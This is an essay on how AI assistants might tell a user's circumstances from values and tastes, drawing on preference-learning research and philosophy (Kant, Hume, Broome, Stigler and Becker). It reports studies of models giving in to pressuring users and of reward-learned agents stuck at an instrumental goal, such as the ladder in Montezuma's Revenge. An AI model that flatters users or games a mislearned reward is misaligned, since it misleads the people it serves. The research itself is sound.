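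Training for warmth still lowered some scores in another of Shi and colleagues' experiments, which used training examples closer to the test questions. Models trained to be warm in every reply kept nearly all their accuracy on common misconceptions, but they did worse on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives otherwise. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, Qwen's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. All three scored higher when trained to match their tone to the task, for instance by using warmth only for emotional support. The test has only 125 questions, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

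Newer models show a related pattern when a prompt asks for accuracy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with simulated users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted. A language model scored each conversation separately for giving in to the user and for failing to acknowledge the user's feelings properly. With a prompt that put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of giving in fell from 64.4% of conversations to 7.4%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, giving in fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

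That prompt also called for a neutral tone, which could explain some of the coldness. However, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy had a similar effect on three of the four models tested. Another prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut how often four models gave in by roughly half or more without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted this prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so the result shows that a model can be both firm and warm, but not that it usually will be.

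Their scoring method also suggests that warmth is partly a matter of content. The judge checks whether a reply would still address the person who wrote in without its warm words. A reply that takes account of a user's fear of needles when suggesting a treatment would pass, because the warmth is partly in the advice. An assistant can't add that kind of warmth without changing the content.

### What happens when users ask for short answers

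Brevity can also change content, because correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on both factual sources and unreliable ones, such as satirical articles. One question was which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the election. A model can answer "Italy" in one word but needs at least a sentence to explain that the story is false.

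When prompts asked for brief answers, 11 of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, than when prompts didn't mention length.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found the opposite effect on other questions. Limits on length, such as 50 words for a maths problem, raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points. But Hakim used only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones, apparently by elaborating too much, so the result doesn't show that short answers are generally more accurate. On reading-comprehension questions in the same set, the length limits did not narrow the gap between large and small models.

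So "be brief", which can be a harmless taste when the question is sound, can be a risk when the question contains a false assumption. A designer could have the assistant work out a full answer first, then shorten it and check that no important claim is missing. This would apply the fixed-content test to each answer, though the check would be only as good as the model doing it.

### Kant and Hume on taste

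Stylistic tastes are preferences, such as for bullet points over paragraphs, that neither change the content of a response nor follow from the user's circumstances. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far such preferences are open to argument.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), distinguishes the agreeable from the beautiful. A man who calls a wine agreeable will accept being corrected to "agreeable to me." If he calls a poem beautiful, he expects everyone else to agree, even though he can't prove it. By this standard, a user who likes bullet points is saying what they find agreeable. A user who finds bulleted condolence letters ugly, and thinks anyone with an ear for language would agree, is making a claim about beauty.

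In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argues that some people judge better than others because they have more practice, notice finer details and are less prejudiced. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. A good copy editor might similarly notice that bullet points have removed the "because" between two claims, so the reader can no longer see that one supports the other.

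Hume also thinks some differences in taste are blameless. He says that a person may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody should try to argue them out of it. An assistant can mention the missing "because" if the user is preparing a report for a client, but it has little reason to object if she is making notes for herself.

### Is taste a third category?

If a user likes bullet points for no further reason, her preference is not a value, because she doesn't treat it as a reason for acting in other situations. It isn't a circumstance either, since she can read paragraphs without difficulty and would learn the same things from them.

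It is more accurate to treat taste as a third category, separate from circumstances and values. A user's enjoyment of lists could be called a circumstance because her brain responds to them much as another person's body reacts to peanuts. But an allergic person would be harmed by peanuts whatever they wanted, while enjoying lists is part of wanting them.

A designer with only two categories could put tastes with values if the aim is to predict which requests will change when a user's situation does, since moving house or getting a raise won't normally affect a liking for bullet points. But tastes belong with circumstances if the aim is to stop an assistant from telling people what they already think, because using bullet points doesn't flatter anyone's opinions. The classification changes even though the user hasn't, so where a two-way boundary places tastes depends on the designer's purpose,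 a problem that a third label would avoid.

### One user, several styles

A person's preferences can also depend on what she is doing. The same woman may want blunt comments on her code and gentle ones on the eulogy she wrote for her father.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this idea. It contains 756 interaction histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In its opening example, a researcher wants her paper to emphasize classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen, because of past disagreements, but computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park. Other preferences concern form, such as wanting instructions as small numbered steps. In a third of the histories, an earlier conversation in a different context reveals a preference that conflicts with the current one. In another third, the user has changed their mind.

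None of the ten models tested could reliably work out which preference applied. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified about 65% of what the user wanted, and only 49% of its inferences were correct. When the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, most models improved by 20 to 30 points on a combined score. Newer models may do better, but they would face the same difficulty if an assistant's memory had kept "prefers blunt feedback" but not that the user was talking about code.

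The users in CUPID are simulated, and a language model was instructed to write conflicting preferences for them. So the benchmark illustrates how one person's preferences can vary, but it can't show how often this happens with real people. CUPID also uses "preference" to cover values, requirements and constraints. The researcher's change of emphasis looks like a response to her circumstances, since she might drop it if Dr. Chen left the project. The woman with the eulogy may like bluntness as much as she always has, and just be grieving.

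### The five tests applied to style

Under the information test, a preference for bullet points counts as a value, because a user can learn that paragraphs explain arguments better and still prefer bullet points. A request for "no hedging" may count as a circumstance, because a user who made it thinking "unlikely" was padding might withdraw it after learning that the word gave information about her risk.

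Under the generality test, a preference for bullet points counts as a circumstance if the user wants them for work but not for letters. For the man with Korean relatives, using honorifics counts as a value if he shows his elders the same respect at dinner and on the phone. It also counts as a value under the endorsement test, since he would be sorry to stop caring about respect. That test gives no clear result for bullet points, because most people would be neither glad nor sorry to stop liking them.

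The choice test would probably class both honorifics and British spelling as circumstances, because people usually learn them as children. The reach test separates them better. The man thinks a cousin who leaves out the honorifics is being rude, while most people who write "colour" don't think Americans are wrong to write "color". A few do, and the test would class their spelling as a value.

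## Stated goals that are means to something else

A user who asks for bullet points usually just wants bullet points, but one who asks for help losing weight may want something else she expects weight loss to bring.

A terminal goal is one a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one they want because they believe it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by observing her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she loves ice cream and eats vegetables for her health, the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

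An instrumental goal involves both circumstances and values because it combines something the person values with a belief about what will happen, and that belief can be wrong. For example, the user who cared how farm animals live bought her usual eggs because she mistakenly believed the hens went outdoors.

### What losing 10 kg might be for

Suppose a woman who weighs 73 kg tells an assistant in January, "I want to lose 10 kg by June." That is about half a kilo a week, which doctors generally consider a safe rate, so the assistant could write a diet plan without asking anything. The table shows three reasons she might have for this goal.

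| What she wants in the end | What she believes | Advice that would help |
|---|---|---|
| To get married in her late mother's dress in June | The dress will fit only if she loses 10 kg | Ask a dressmaker whether the seams can be let out before starting a diet |
| To lower her blood pressure | Losing weight won't help until she has lost all 10 kg | Forget the deadline, lose weight steadily and eat less salt, because smaller losses help too |
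| To win a judo tournament in June | She would do better in the under-63 kg category | Ask her coach about the under-70 kg category, because losing 10 kg could cost her strength |

The bride may not need to lose any weight, and the woman with high blood pressure doesn't need to lose it by June. The judo player does need to lose the full amount by that date, if she is right about her weight category.

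Suppose a bride wants to lose 10 kg so that she can fit into her mother's dress. If the dressmaker finds enough spare fabric in the seams, she can drop the diet. Her values, her body and the dress are the same as before, and only her belief that the dress won't fit without a diet has changed. An assistant that had stored "wants to lose 10 kg" would have kept the part of her request most likely to go out of date. It would do better to store three entries: she wants to wear her mother's dress, the dress is too tight, and she thinks she must lose 10 kg to get into it. The first belongs with her values and the second with her circumstances. The third is a belief, which a model with only those two categories can't classify.

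### An agent that never reaches its goal

Confusing a means with an end can be disastrous even when the person is right about what leads to what. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a small artificial example, in which an agent moves between three states:

- In the common state, the agent earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of succeeding, say 1%.
- If it succeeds, it arrives at the instrumental goal, which costs it 1 for every step it spends there. It can stay or move on.
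- If it moves on, it reaches the terminal goal, earns a large reward, say 20, and then returns to the common state.

The person wants the agent to earn the most per step on average, and the best policy is always to move on. The agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step at each goal. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

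Now suppose the developer makes one mistake in the reward function, setting the reward at the instrumental goal to 1 instead of −1. A full round then yields 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this faulty reward will therefore stay there forever, even though the reward at the terminal goal is still 20 times as high. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Any mistaken reward above about 0.2 would have had the same effect.

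### How learning from choices causes the mistake

The reward of a state is what the person gets from the agent being in it. The anticipated reward is what the person can expect from then on if the agent acts as well as possible. Researchers call the anticipated reward the "value" of a state, but it isn't a value in the sense of something a person cares about for its own sake.

| State | Reward | Anticipated reward, compared with the common state |
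|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself, but its anticipated reward is high because the long wait is over and the agent is one step from earning 20.

Developers often estimate a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which clip they prefer. The standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, just as a car buyer considers how well each car will age.

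Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step. The value of the starting state cancels out, so the person chooses by the anticipated reward of the state where each clip ends. The standard method attributes the choice to the reward of that state. With enough clips, it learns the right-hand column of the table but treats it as the middle column. An agent trained this way would stay at the instrumental goal, counting a reward of 18.6 for every step it spent there.

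Longer clips lead the method to learn a mixture of the two columns. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion, β, by writing the learned reward as

(1 − β) × reward + β × anticipated reward,

apart from a change of scale. With the numbers above, the agent behaves correctly if β is 6% and gets stuck if it is 7%. The paper's general theorem is that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome in this example if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

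The proof that one-step clips cause the mistake assumes unlimited data, comparisons that link all the states, and people whose choices follow a particular formula. The result about the stuck agent also assumes that people anticipate future rewards correctly. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture. They leave a theorem about more complex environments to future work, but expect similar trouble wherever what people want can't happen often and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

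As evidence from a working system, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned from human feedback to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI trained on therapists' choices might learn to reward each short success. Because a cured patient would provide no more of them, the AI could score highest by never going beyond the first minute.

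A user who diets for a wedding can repeat the dieting, though the wedding happens only once. If a diet app scores a point for every kilo a user loses, and no points are subtracted for kilos regained, it will score higher with someone who loses and regains the same 5 kg every year than with someone who keeps it off. The designer can fix this by subtracting a point for every kilo regained. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that rewards for progress can be designed this way without changing which behaviour is best. But the designer has to know that losing weight is only progress towards something else, and a system that learned its rewards from people's choices may not contain that information.

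Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose estimating rewards and anticipated rewards separately. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. Interpreting her choice as if her beliefs were correct would lead to the conclusion that she likes the left edge. With their method, her choice can instead be attributed to what she expects to happen after the robot gets there, and they prove that the method recovers her goal despite her false belief. The proof assumes that she has one consistent picture of the future, in which nothing the robot does has a permanent effect, so it fits a game that goes on indefinitely better than a one-time event such as a wedding.

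### Asking why

An assistant that can hold a conversation can ask users for their reasons instead of relying on their choices. Decision analysts and market researchers have done this for decades, using almost the same question.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are what a person cares about in a decision, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve those. His *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that people should work out their values before looking at the alternatives. The 2018 blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* lists four questions that help with this, taken from a textbook by Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, as from the bride's diet to the dress,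 and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from the dress back to other means, such as the dressmaker.

JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, explains why analysts separate the two kinds of objective. A pipeline company wants fewer accidents partly because accidents kill people. If it scores its options on both accidents and deaths, it counts the same benefit twice. An assistant could make this mistake with the bride by giving each plan points for kilos lost and for whether the dress fits. A diet would earn points for both, but going to the dressmaker would earn points only for fit, so the assistant might recommend five months of dieting to someone who doesn't mind what she weighs.

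Market researchers use a method called laddering. According to Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, the interviewer first asks how several brands differ and which side of each difference the person prefers. The interviewer then keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" The answers are supposed to lead from attributes of the product, through their consequences, to personal values. One woman's answers about snacks formed this chain:

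flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

One shopper prefers flavoured chips because she eats fewer of them when the taste is strong. A shopping assistant with only her purchase history might infer that she loves strong flavours and recommend a bigger bag.

People often can't say why something matters to them. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen without it, which tends to help people who have never thought about their reasons. When the subject becomes too personal, people may fall silent, change the subject or give a superficial answer. The interviewer can then return to it later, or ask about other people instead. Reynolds and Gutman also mention that the interviewer can reveal something personal, "typically fabricated", to put the person at ease, though they call this the most dangerous option. An assistant should not do this,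 because it would be lying to get private information.

A bigger problem is that people may invent an answer without realizing it. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then asked them to explain their choice, sometimes after secretly handing them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap, and some explained their choice by citing features, such as earrings, that the face they originally chose didn't have. The woman in the snack study may have eaten flavoured chips for years because she likes them, and thought of her figure only when an interviewer asked for the fourth time why something mattered.

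Nothing marks the end of the chain, either. The interviewer could have asked why self-esteem was important, and the woman could probably have found an answer. A summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an objective can be an end in one decision and a means in another. A couple planning their wedding may want a happy day for its own sake, but when they plan their life together, that day may be a means to getting on with their in-laws. Sen raises the same difficulty when he points out that nobody can show a judgment to be basic.

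The last answer also may not be the most important one. In a review of Henry Richardson's 1994 book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver quotes Richardson's view that some of people's firmest judgments about what to do are also the most concrete. The bride may be certain that she wants to wear this dress but have no settled opinion about the importance of family traditions. If she says, "My mother wore it, and she died last year," the assistant has learned enough, and it would be unkind to ask why that matters.

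### Means that are part of the end

Some goals are hard to classify as either a means or an end. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argues that philosophers often merge two separate questions. One is whether people value something for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The other is whether it is good in itself or owes its goodness to something outside it. In her example, a mink coat keeps out the cold, but people who want one wouldn't exchange it for a warmer plastic parka. They value the coat for its own sake, although its goodness depends on facts about the people who wear it and their lives.

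Similarly, the bride wants the wedding dress because of its history, so she wouldn't accept an exact copy. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post that builds on Korsgaard's paper, says that people can value a memento for the connection it gives them to someone they love, without wanting that connection for any further purpose. When the bride says "because my mother wore it," she is explaining what makes the dress special. An assistant that mistook this for what she hopes the dress will achieve might classify it as a means of remembering her mother and suggest carrying a photograph instead.

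An activity can also be part of an end. If a woman swims with her sister every Sunday because they are close, the swimming both produces closeness and is part of it, since being close partly consists of spending time together. Clemen and Reilly's list includes a question for such cases: "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?"

An assistant could instead ask whether the user would skip the activity if she could get the result without it. The bride would gladly skip the diet if the dress already fitted. The judo player might skip the diet too, but she wouldn't want a medal for a tournament she hadn't fought in. For her, losing weight is a means to competing, and competing is part of what she wants.

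### Ends that change along the way

So far, each woman has had a definite end in mind before she spoke to the assistant. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people often don't. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he criticizes the idea that people's aims are good only if they match a fixed end that already exists, as if a person had a built-in purpose, the way an acorn was once thought to be meant to become an oak.

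The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his alternative with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but it is narrow and her balance is poor. After thinking about the fall, she decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all, so considering the means has changed how she values the end.

Dewey also thought that people work out how much different qualities matter to them while they are choosing. A man who normally buys cheap, durable clothes may want a stylish suit for job interviews, and he can't tell from his previous purchases how much weight to give style over price and durability. An assistant that had stored "prefers cheap clothes" couldn't tell from that note either.

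A critic could answer that the walker already had a fixed end, since she gave up on the lake to avoid getting hurt. Dewey accepts that deliberation has to start from things people already care about, and adds that they can question those things on another occasion. The critic is right that the walker can tell her means from her ends at any given moment. But Dewey's reply shows that what she treats as an end now may not remain one, so an assistant should treat a goal recorded in January as a record of what the user wanted then.

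*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) describes a less drastic kind of change called specification, which means making a vague end more definite. It differs from finding a means to the end and from deducing what to do from a rule. The woman with high blood pressure might begin by wanting to be healthy and come to understand this as being able to cycle to work without getting out of breath. Cycling to work is then part of what she means by good health, as well as a cause of it. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes choosing the version of an end that best fits everything else the person wants. Cycling would fit well if she also wanted to drive less, and badly if she had to take two children to school.

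People can also replace an end altogether. Garver gives the example of someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more she learns about medicine. On Richardson's account, no principle determines when this reflection has to stop, and it is up to her to decide when she has thought enough.

If people partly form their ends while thinking about them, an assistant that uses laddering, repeatedly asking "why?", may also help create the value it then records. Someone led by these questions from snacks to self-esteem may start to see her snacks as a matter of self-esteem. A good friend's questions can have the same effect, and it isn't always bad, but the assistant shouldn't treat her final answer as a value she already held.

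### When to look behind a stated goal

The reason to look behind a stated goal is that people often overlook what matters to them. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people facing important decisions often fail to list up to half of the objectives they later recognize as important. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite a related concern that people may solve the wrong problem, using objectives they wouldn't consider the most critical if they thought about it. The bride, for example, might go hungry for five months because she hadn't thought of calling a dressmaker.

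But the user usually knows far more about her life than the assistant does. She may have tried the dressmaker already, have several reasons for losing weight, or prefer not to discuss them. Guessing is riskier than asking, because if the assistant wrongly assumes that she wants to look slim in the photographs and suggests a more flattering dress, it will have ignored her request for a diet plan and insulted her as well.

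How far the assistant looks for the purpose behind a goal should therefore depend on how much the advice would change and how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who asks for the next train to Leeds needs a time, whatever she plans to do there. For a goal that will take five months, one question about its purpose is reasonable. The assistant can also give the diet plan and add, "If this is to fit into particular clothes, a dressmaker may be able to let them out." This corrects a possible false belief without asking the user to explain herself. If she replies that she wants to lose the weight anyway, the assistant should help her do it. It should be more cautious if she already weighs very little, because losing more could harm her, whatever her reason.

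### The five tests applied to the diet and the dress

The information test is more useful for stated goals than for the other difficult cases, because a designer can apply it separately to the means and the end. A bride dieting to fit into her wedding dress would give up the diet if she learned that the dressmaker could alter the dress, so the diet counts as a circumstance. She would still want to wear the dress, so that counts as a value. "Circumstance" isn't quite the right label for the diet, since what changed was her belief, but the test does identify the part of her goal that depends on the facts.

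The generality test is less helpful. The diet looks like a value because it affects her breakfasts, restaurant meals and weekends, but it also looks like a circumstance because it will end the day after the wedding.

The result of the endorsement test depends on how the assistant words the question. The bride would be glad to stop wanting to lose weight if the dress already fitted. But she would be alarmed to stop wanting it now, because she thinks dieting is the only way she will fit into the dress.

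Under the choice test, the diet counts as a value for all three women because each decided to lose weight. That includes the one who decided to because of her blood pressure, even if she couldn't have avoided the condition.

The reach test counts the diet as a circumstance or a taste, since none of the dieters thinks that other people should lose 10 kg. But the bride doesn't think other women should get married in their mothers' dresses either, so the test puts her means, losing weight, in the same category as her end, wearing the dress.

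## Whether every difference in values can be redescribed as a difference in circumstances

The bride's wish to get married in her mother's dress has a history. If her parents had taught her that weddings are silly, she might have given the dress to a charity shop. Her upbringing is a fact about her life, as her income and her dress size are, so perhaps her values are only circumstances that nobody has described in enough detail. The argument for this view has four steps:

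1. When two people have different preferences, something caused the difference.
2. Anyone who describes the two people's situations can include that cause.
3. Once the descriptions include every such cause, both people have the same preferences about the situations described.
4. People therefore differ only in their circumstances, and no differences in values remain.

If the argument worked, a user model would need to contain only the user's circumstances, and a developer could supply one utility function for everybody. There would be no boundary to draw between circumstances and values, because users would differ only in their circumstances.

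### Economists who tried to explain differences in taste away

Stigler and Becker (1977) said that when people behave differently, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes. Their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), is a Latin maxim that people usually take to mean that argument is pointless once a disagreement comes down to taste. Stigler and Becker thought that nobody argues about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they are the same for everyone and will still be there next year.

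In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", Stigler and Becker use "prices" in a broad sense. In their theory, people want music appreciation rather than concerts or recordings themselves, and they produce it from their time and their skill as listeners. Suppose an hour of listening costs Clara and Dev $20 each in lost wages. Clara has had years of practice and gets four units of appreciation from the hour, while Dev gets one. Appreciation costs Clara $5 a unit and Dev $20, so she consumes more of it even though they have the same utility function. Listening also adds to her skill, which lowers the price further, so to an observer she seems to be developing a taste for music.

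Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, and so more expensive. If users won't give up euphoria, they take more and more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. Advertising also fits the theory, because it changes what people believe a product will do for them, and so how much they think they get for their money.

The two economists offered this as a hypothesis that nobody could prove directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explained. They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

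Other economists used the argument to compare how well off different people are. Many of their colleagues thought that a person's preferences were the only evidence of their wellbeing. Makena's preferences might show that she is better off eating meat than fish, and Laurence's that he is better off eating fish, but neither shows whether Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) uses this example to introduce extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. If everyone had the same extended preferences, their shared ranking could settle who was better off.

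Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1972 that everyone shares what he called a fundamental preference. He reasoned that if two people's preferences differ, something about the people must differ too. "Let us place this 'something' within the object of the preferences," he wrote, and he thought the two people's preferences would then be identical. Broome (1993) quotes the passage from an English translation in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*.

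John Harsanyi reached the same conclusion from psychology. He held that each person's genes and experiences determine their preferences according to general laws. Suppose one person prefers living adventurously and having a taste for adventure, while another prefers living quietly and having a taste for quiet. As Greaves and Lederman explain his view, the two seem to disagree only because these descriptions leave out what caused each taste. If the descriptions included the causes, both people would rank the two lives the same way.

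In a 1978 paper, translated into Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), Kenneth Arrow expanded the list of goods to include everything that affects a person's satisfaction, such as both wine and the ability to enjoy it. People can't transfer that ability as they can wine, but Arrow thought this affected only which options were available, not how people ranked them. If the list is complete, everyone should have the same utility function.

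Arrow had two doubts about his proposal. If another person's satisfaction depends on an inner quality that Arrow lacks, he can only guess what it is like to have it, and his guess may differ from that person's own judgment. He also worried that reducing people to a list of qualities denied their individuality, though he said he couldn't express this worry well and wasn't sure he would defend it.

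### Broome's reply

Broome accepts that preferences have causes. He rejects the third step because writing a cause of someone's preferences into a description doesn't make it one of the things they are choosing between.

His main example is a person who cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and whose preferences depend on age, *t*:

*U*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

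Suppose a person gives comfort a weight of 0.3 and excitement a weight of 0.7 at age 30, and the reverse at 70. They can have either 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, or 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If utility is the weighted sum of the natural logarithms of these amounts, the first option gives the 30-year-old 0.3 × 4.09 + 0.7 × 3.69 = 3.81, and the second gives 3.97, so they choose the option with more excitement. At 70, the two utilities are swapped, and the same person chooses the option with more comfort.

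The utility of (60, 40) rises from 3.81 to 3.97 between the ages of 30 and 70, which might suggest that someone with that bundle would like to be older. To show that it doesn't, Broome multiplies the whole formula by 100/*t*:

*V*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

At any given age, this multiplies both bundles' scores by the same positive number, so the person's choices don't change.

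| Formula | Age | (60, 40) | (40, 60) | Preferred bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | 30 | 3.81 | 3.97 | (40, 60) |
| *U* | 70 | 3.97 | 3.81 | (60, 40) |
| *V* | 30 | 12.70 | 13.24 | (40, 60) |
| *V* | 70 | 5.68 | 5.44 | (60, 40) |

*U* and *V* represent the same preferences and the same effect of age on them. But the score of (60, 40) rises with age under *U* and falls under *V*, so neither formula shows whether the person likes getting older. The scores can be compared only within a row, where they show which option the person prefers.

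Broome uses a semicolon to mark the difference, with the objects of preference, comfort and excitement, before it and age after it. Age is a parameter, meaning it determines the person's preferences but is not one of the things they rank.

The same mistake can affect an assistant's advice. Broome discusses Menahem Yaari's 1978 model of addiction, in which drinking whisky now makes a person want it more later. In a simple version, the person's utility later is *w*₁*w*₂ + *b*₂, where *w*₁ is the whisky they drank earlier, and *w*₂ and *b*₂ are the whisky and bread they consume later. For someone who later has one whisky and two pieces of bread, utility is 3 if they had one whisky earlier and 5 if they had three. An assistant that tried to raise this utility would encourage early drinking. Dividing the formula by *w*₁ leaves the person's later preferences unchanged, but the utilities become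 3 and 1.67, so the assistant would discourage early drinking. The person may have no preference about how much they drank earlier.

Broome applies the point to his own career. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the reverse. He knows he would care less about knowledge if he were a financial adviser, but because he cares about it now, he still prefers the academic's life even when each life is described along with its values and their causes. Kolm seems to assume that thinking about a cause frees a person from its influence, which Broome calls a fantasy.

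In Harsanyi's version, the psychological laws are the same for everyone, so one formula covers everybody. Broome accepts this too. But people covered by the same formula can still have different preferences, because it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes, just as the formula about comfort contains one ranking for 30-year-olds and another for 70-year-olds.

### A second route to shared preferences

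Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work, one that doesn't depend on causes. If Broome had all of a financial adviser's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would be left. The adviser's life would therefore be exactly as good for him as it is for the adviser, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should all rank any two such lives the same way.

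Broome agrees with everything except the last step. People can make mistakes about what is good for them, so the argument applies at most to rational, well-informed people. Even they may disagree, because Broome values adding to knowledge and the adviser values an opulent life. Broome doubts that either of them is wrong, or that any scale could rank every pair of lives.

A critic might object that extended preferences are confused because nobody can become someone else. Greaves and Lederman answer that people often have preferences about things they know won't happen. For example, Makena can prefer to be cured of an illness even if she knows she will always have it. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense but agree with Broome that people don't all have the same ones. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, also allows them to differ. He suggests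 that people should consider other lives with sympathy, meaning care for the person living them, instead of imagining that they are that person.

Broome and the financial adviser would rank the same two lives differently even if we counted every cause of a preference as a circumstance. Someone could defend the original conclusion that way, since people would then differ only in their circumstances by definition, but an assistant helping the two choose a career would still need to know what each cares about.

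### One item in several roles

Broome replies by distinguishing two roles that an item can play. The same item can play both, so the distinction doesn't sort items into two groups. He compares this with saying that an alderman is not an almoner, which distinguishes the two offices even though one person can hold both.

He supposes, for example, that comfort is addictive, so the weight a person puts on it depends on how much they already have. Someone with 60 units of comfort prefers (60, 40), and someone with 40 prefers (40, 60). Comfort is then both a cause of the preference and part of what the person is choosing.

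Assuming that the person already has the comfort in each bundle does not show which bundle is better for them overall. *U* and *V* represent the same preferences, but they rank the bundles differently under this assumption. Using *U*, both bundles score 3.93. Using *V*, (60, 40) scores 6.55 and (40, 60) scores 9.83.

Low income can have three roles in a user's life. It limits what she can buy, which makes it a circumstance. It may have taught her to hate waste, which makes it a cause of one of her values. She may also want to earn more, which makes it an object of preference. In the textbook account of choice, the outcome of a plan *x* in circumstances *c* has the utility *u*(*o*(*x*, *c*)). Broome's semicolon adds the causes of her preferences, φ:

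*u*(*o*(*x*, *c*); φ)

Her income can appear in both *c* and φ. A raise changes *c* immediately and lets her afford better food, but she may go on hating waste for decades. An assistant that stored only "low income" would delete the entry after the raise and start suggesting recipes that leave her with half an unused cabbage.

The distinction between these roles doesn't depend on what a designer is building, which supports a principled boundary. But an item has one of these roles only in a particular choice, and a user model usually stores the item without recording the choice.

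Broome's objection doesn't apply as directly to Stigler and Becker. Clara's skill not only causes her to prefer music but also changes what she gets from an hour of listening, so it is a circumstance in the sense used here. If Dev wants to enjoy opera but finds it incomprehensible, Stigler and Becker's explanation may be right, and an assistant could help him by recommending an introductory course.

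Stigler and Becker's explanation works less well for a user who keeps halal. If she avoided pork only because she lacked the skill to enjoy it, she should be happy to acquire the skill for free, but a believer would refuse. Stigler and Becker could answer that everyone wants a clear conscience, and that eating pork would trouble hers more than other people's. That is true, but it would trouble her more because she cares about obeying God, so her values are still part of the explanation. The claim that everyone has the same tastes is also very hard to test if an economist can add a new commodity, such as a clear conscience, whenever someone's behaviour doesn't fit.

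The hypothesis is easier to defend as a method for economists. It discourages them from citing a change in tastes whenever they can't explain something otherwise, and Stigler and Becker used it to predict how addicts respond to taxes. But this doesn't mean an assistant can do without a record of what its user likes. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) describes tastes as intractable but indispensable, because tastes and expectations together determine people's choices.

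### Context and preference in machine learning

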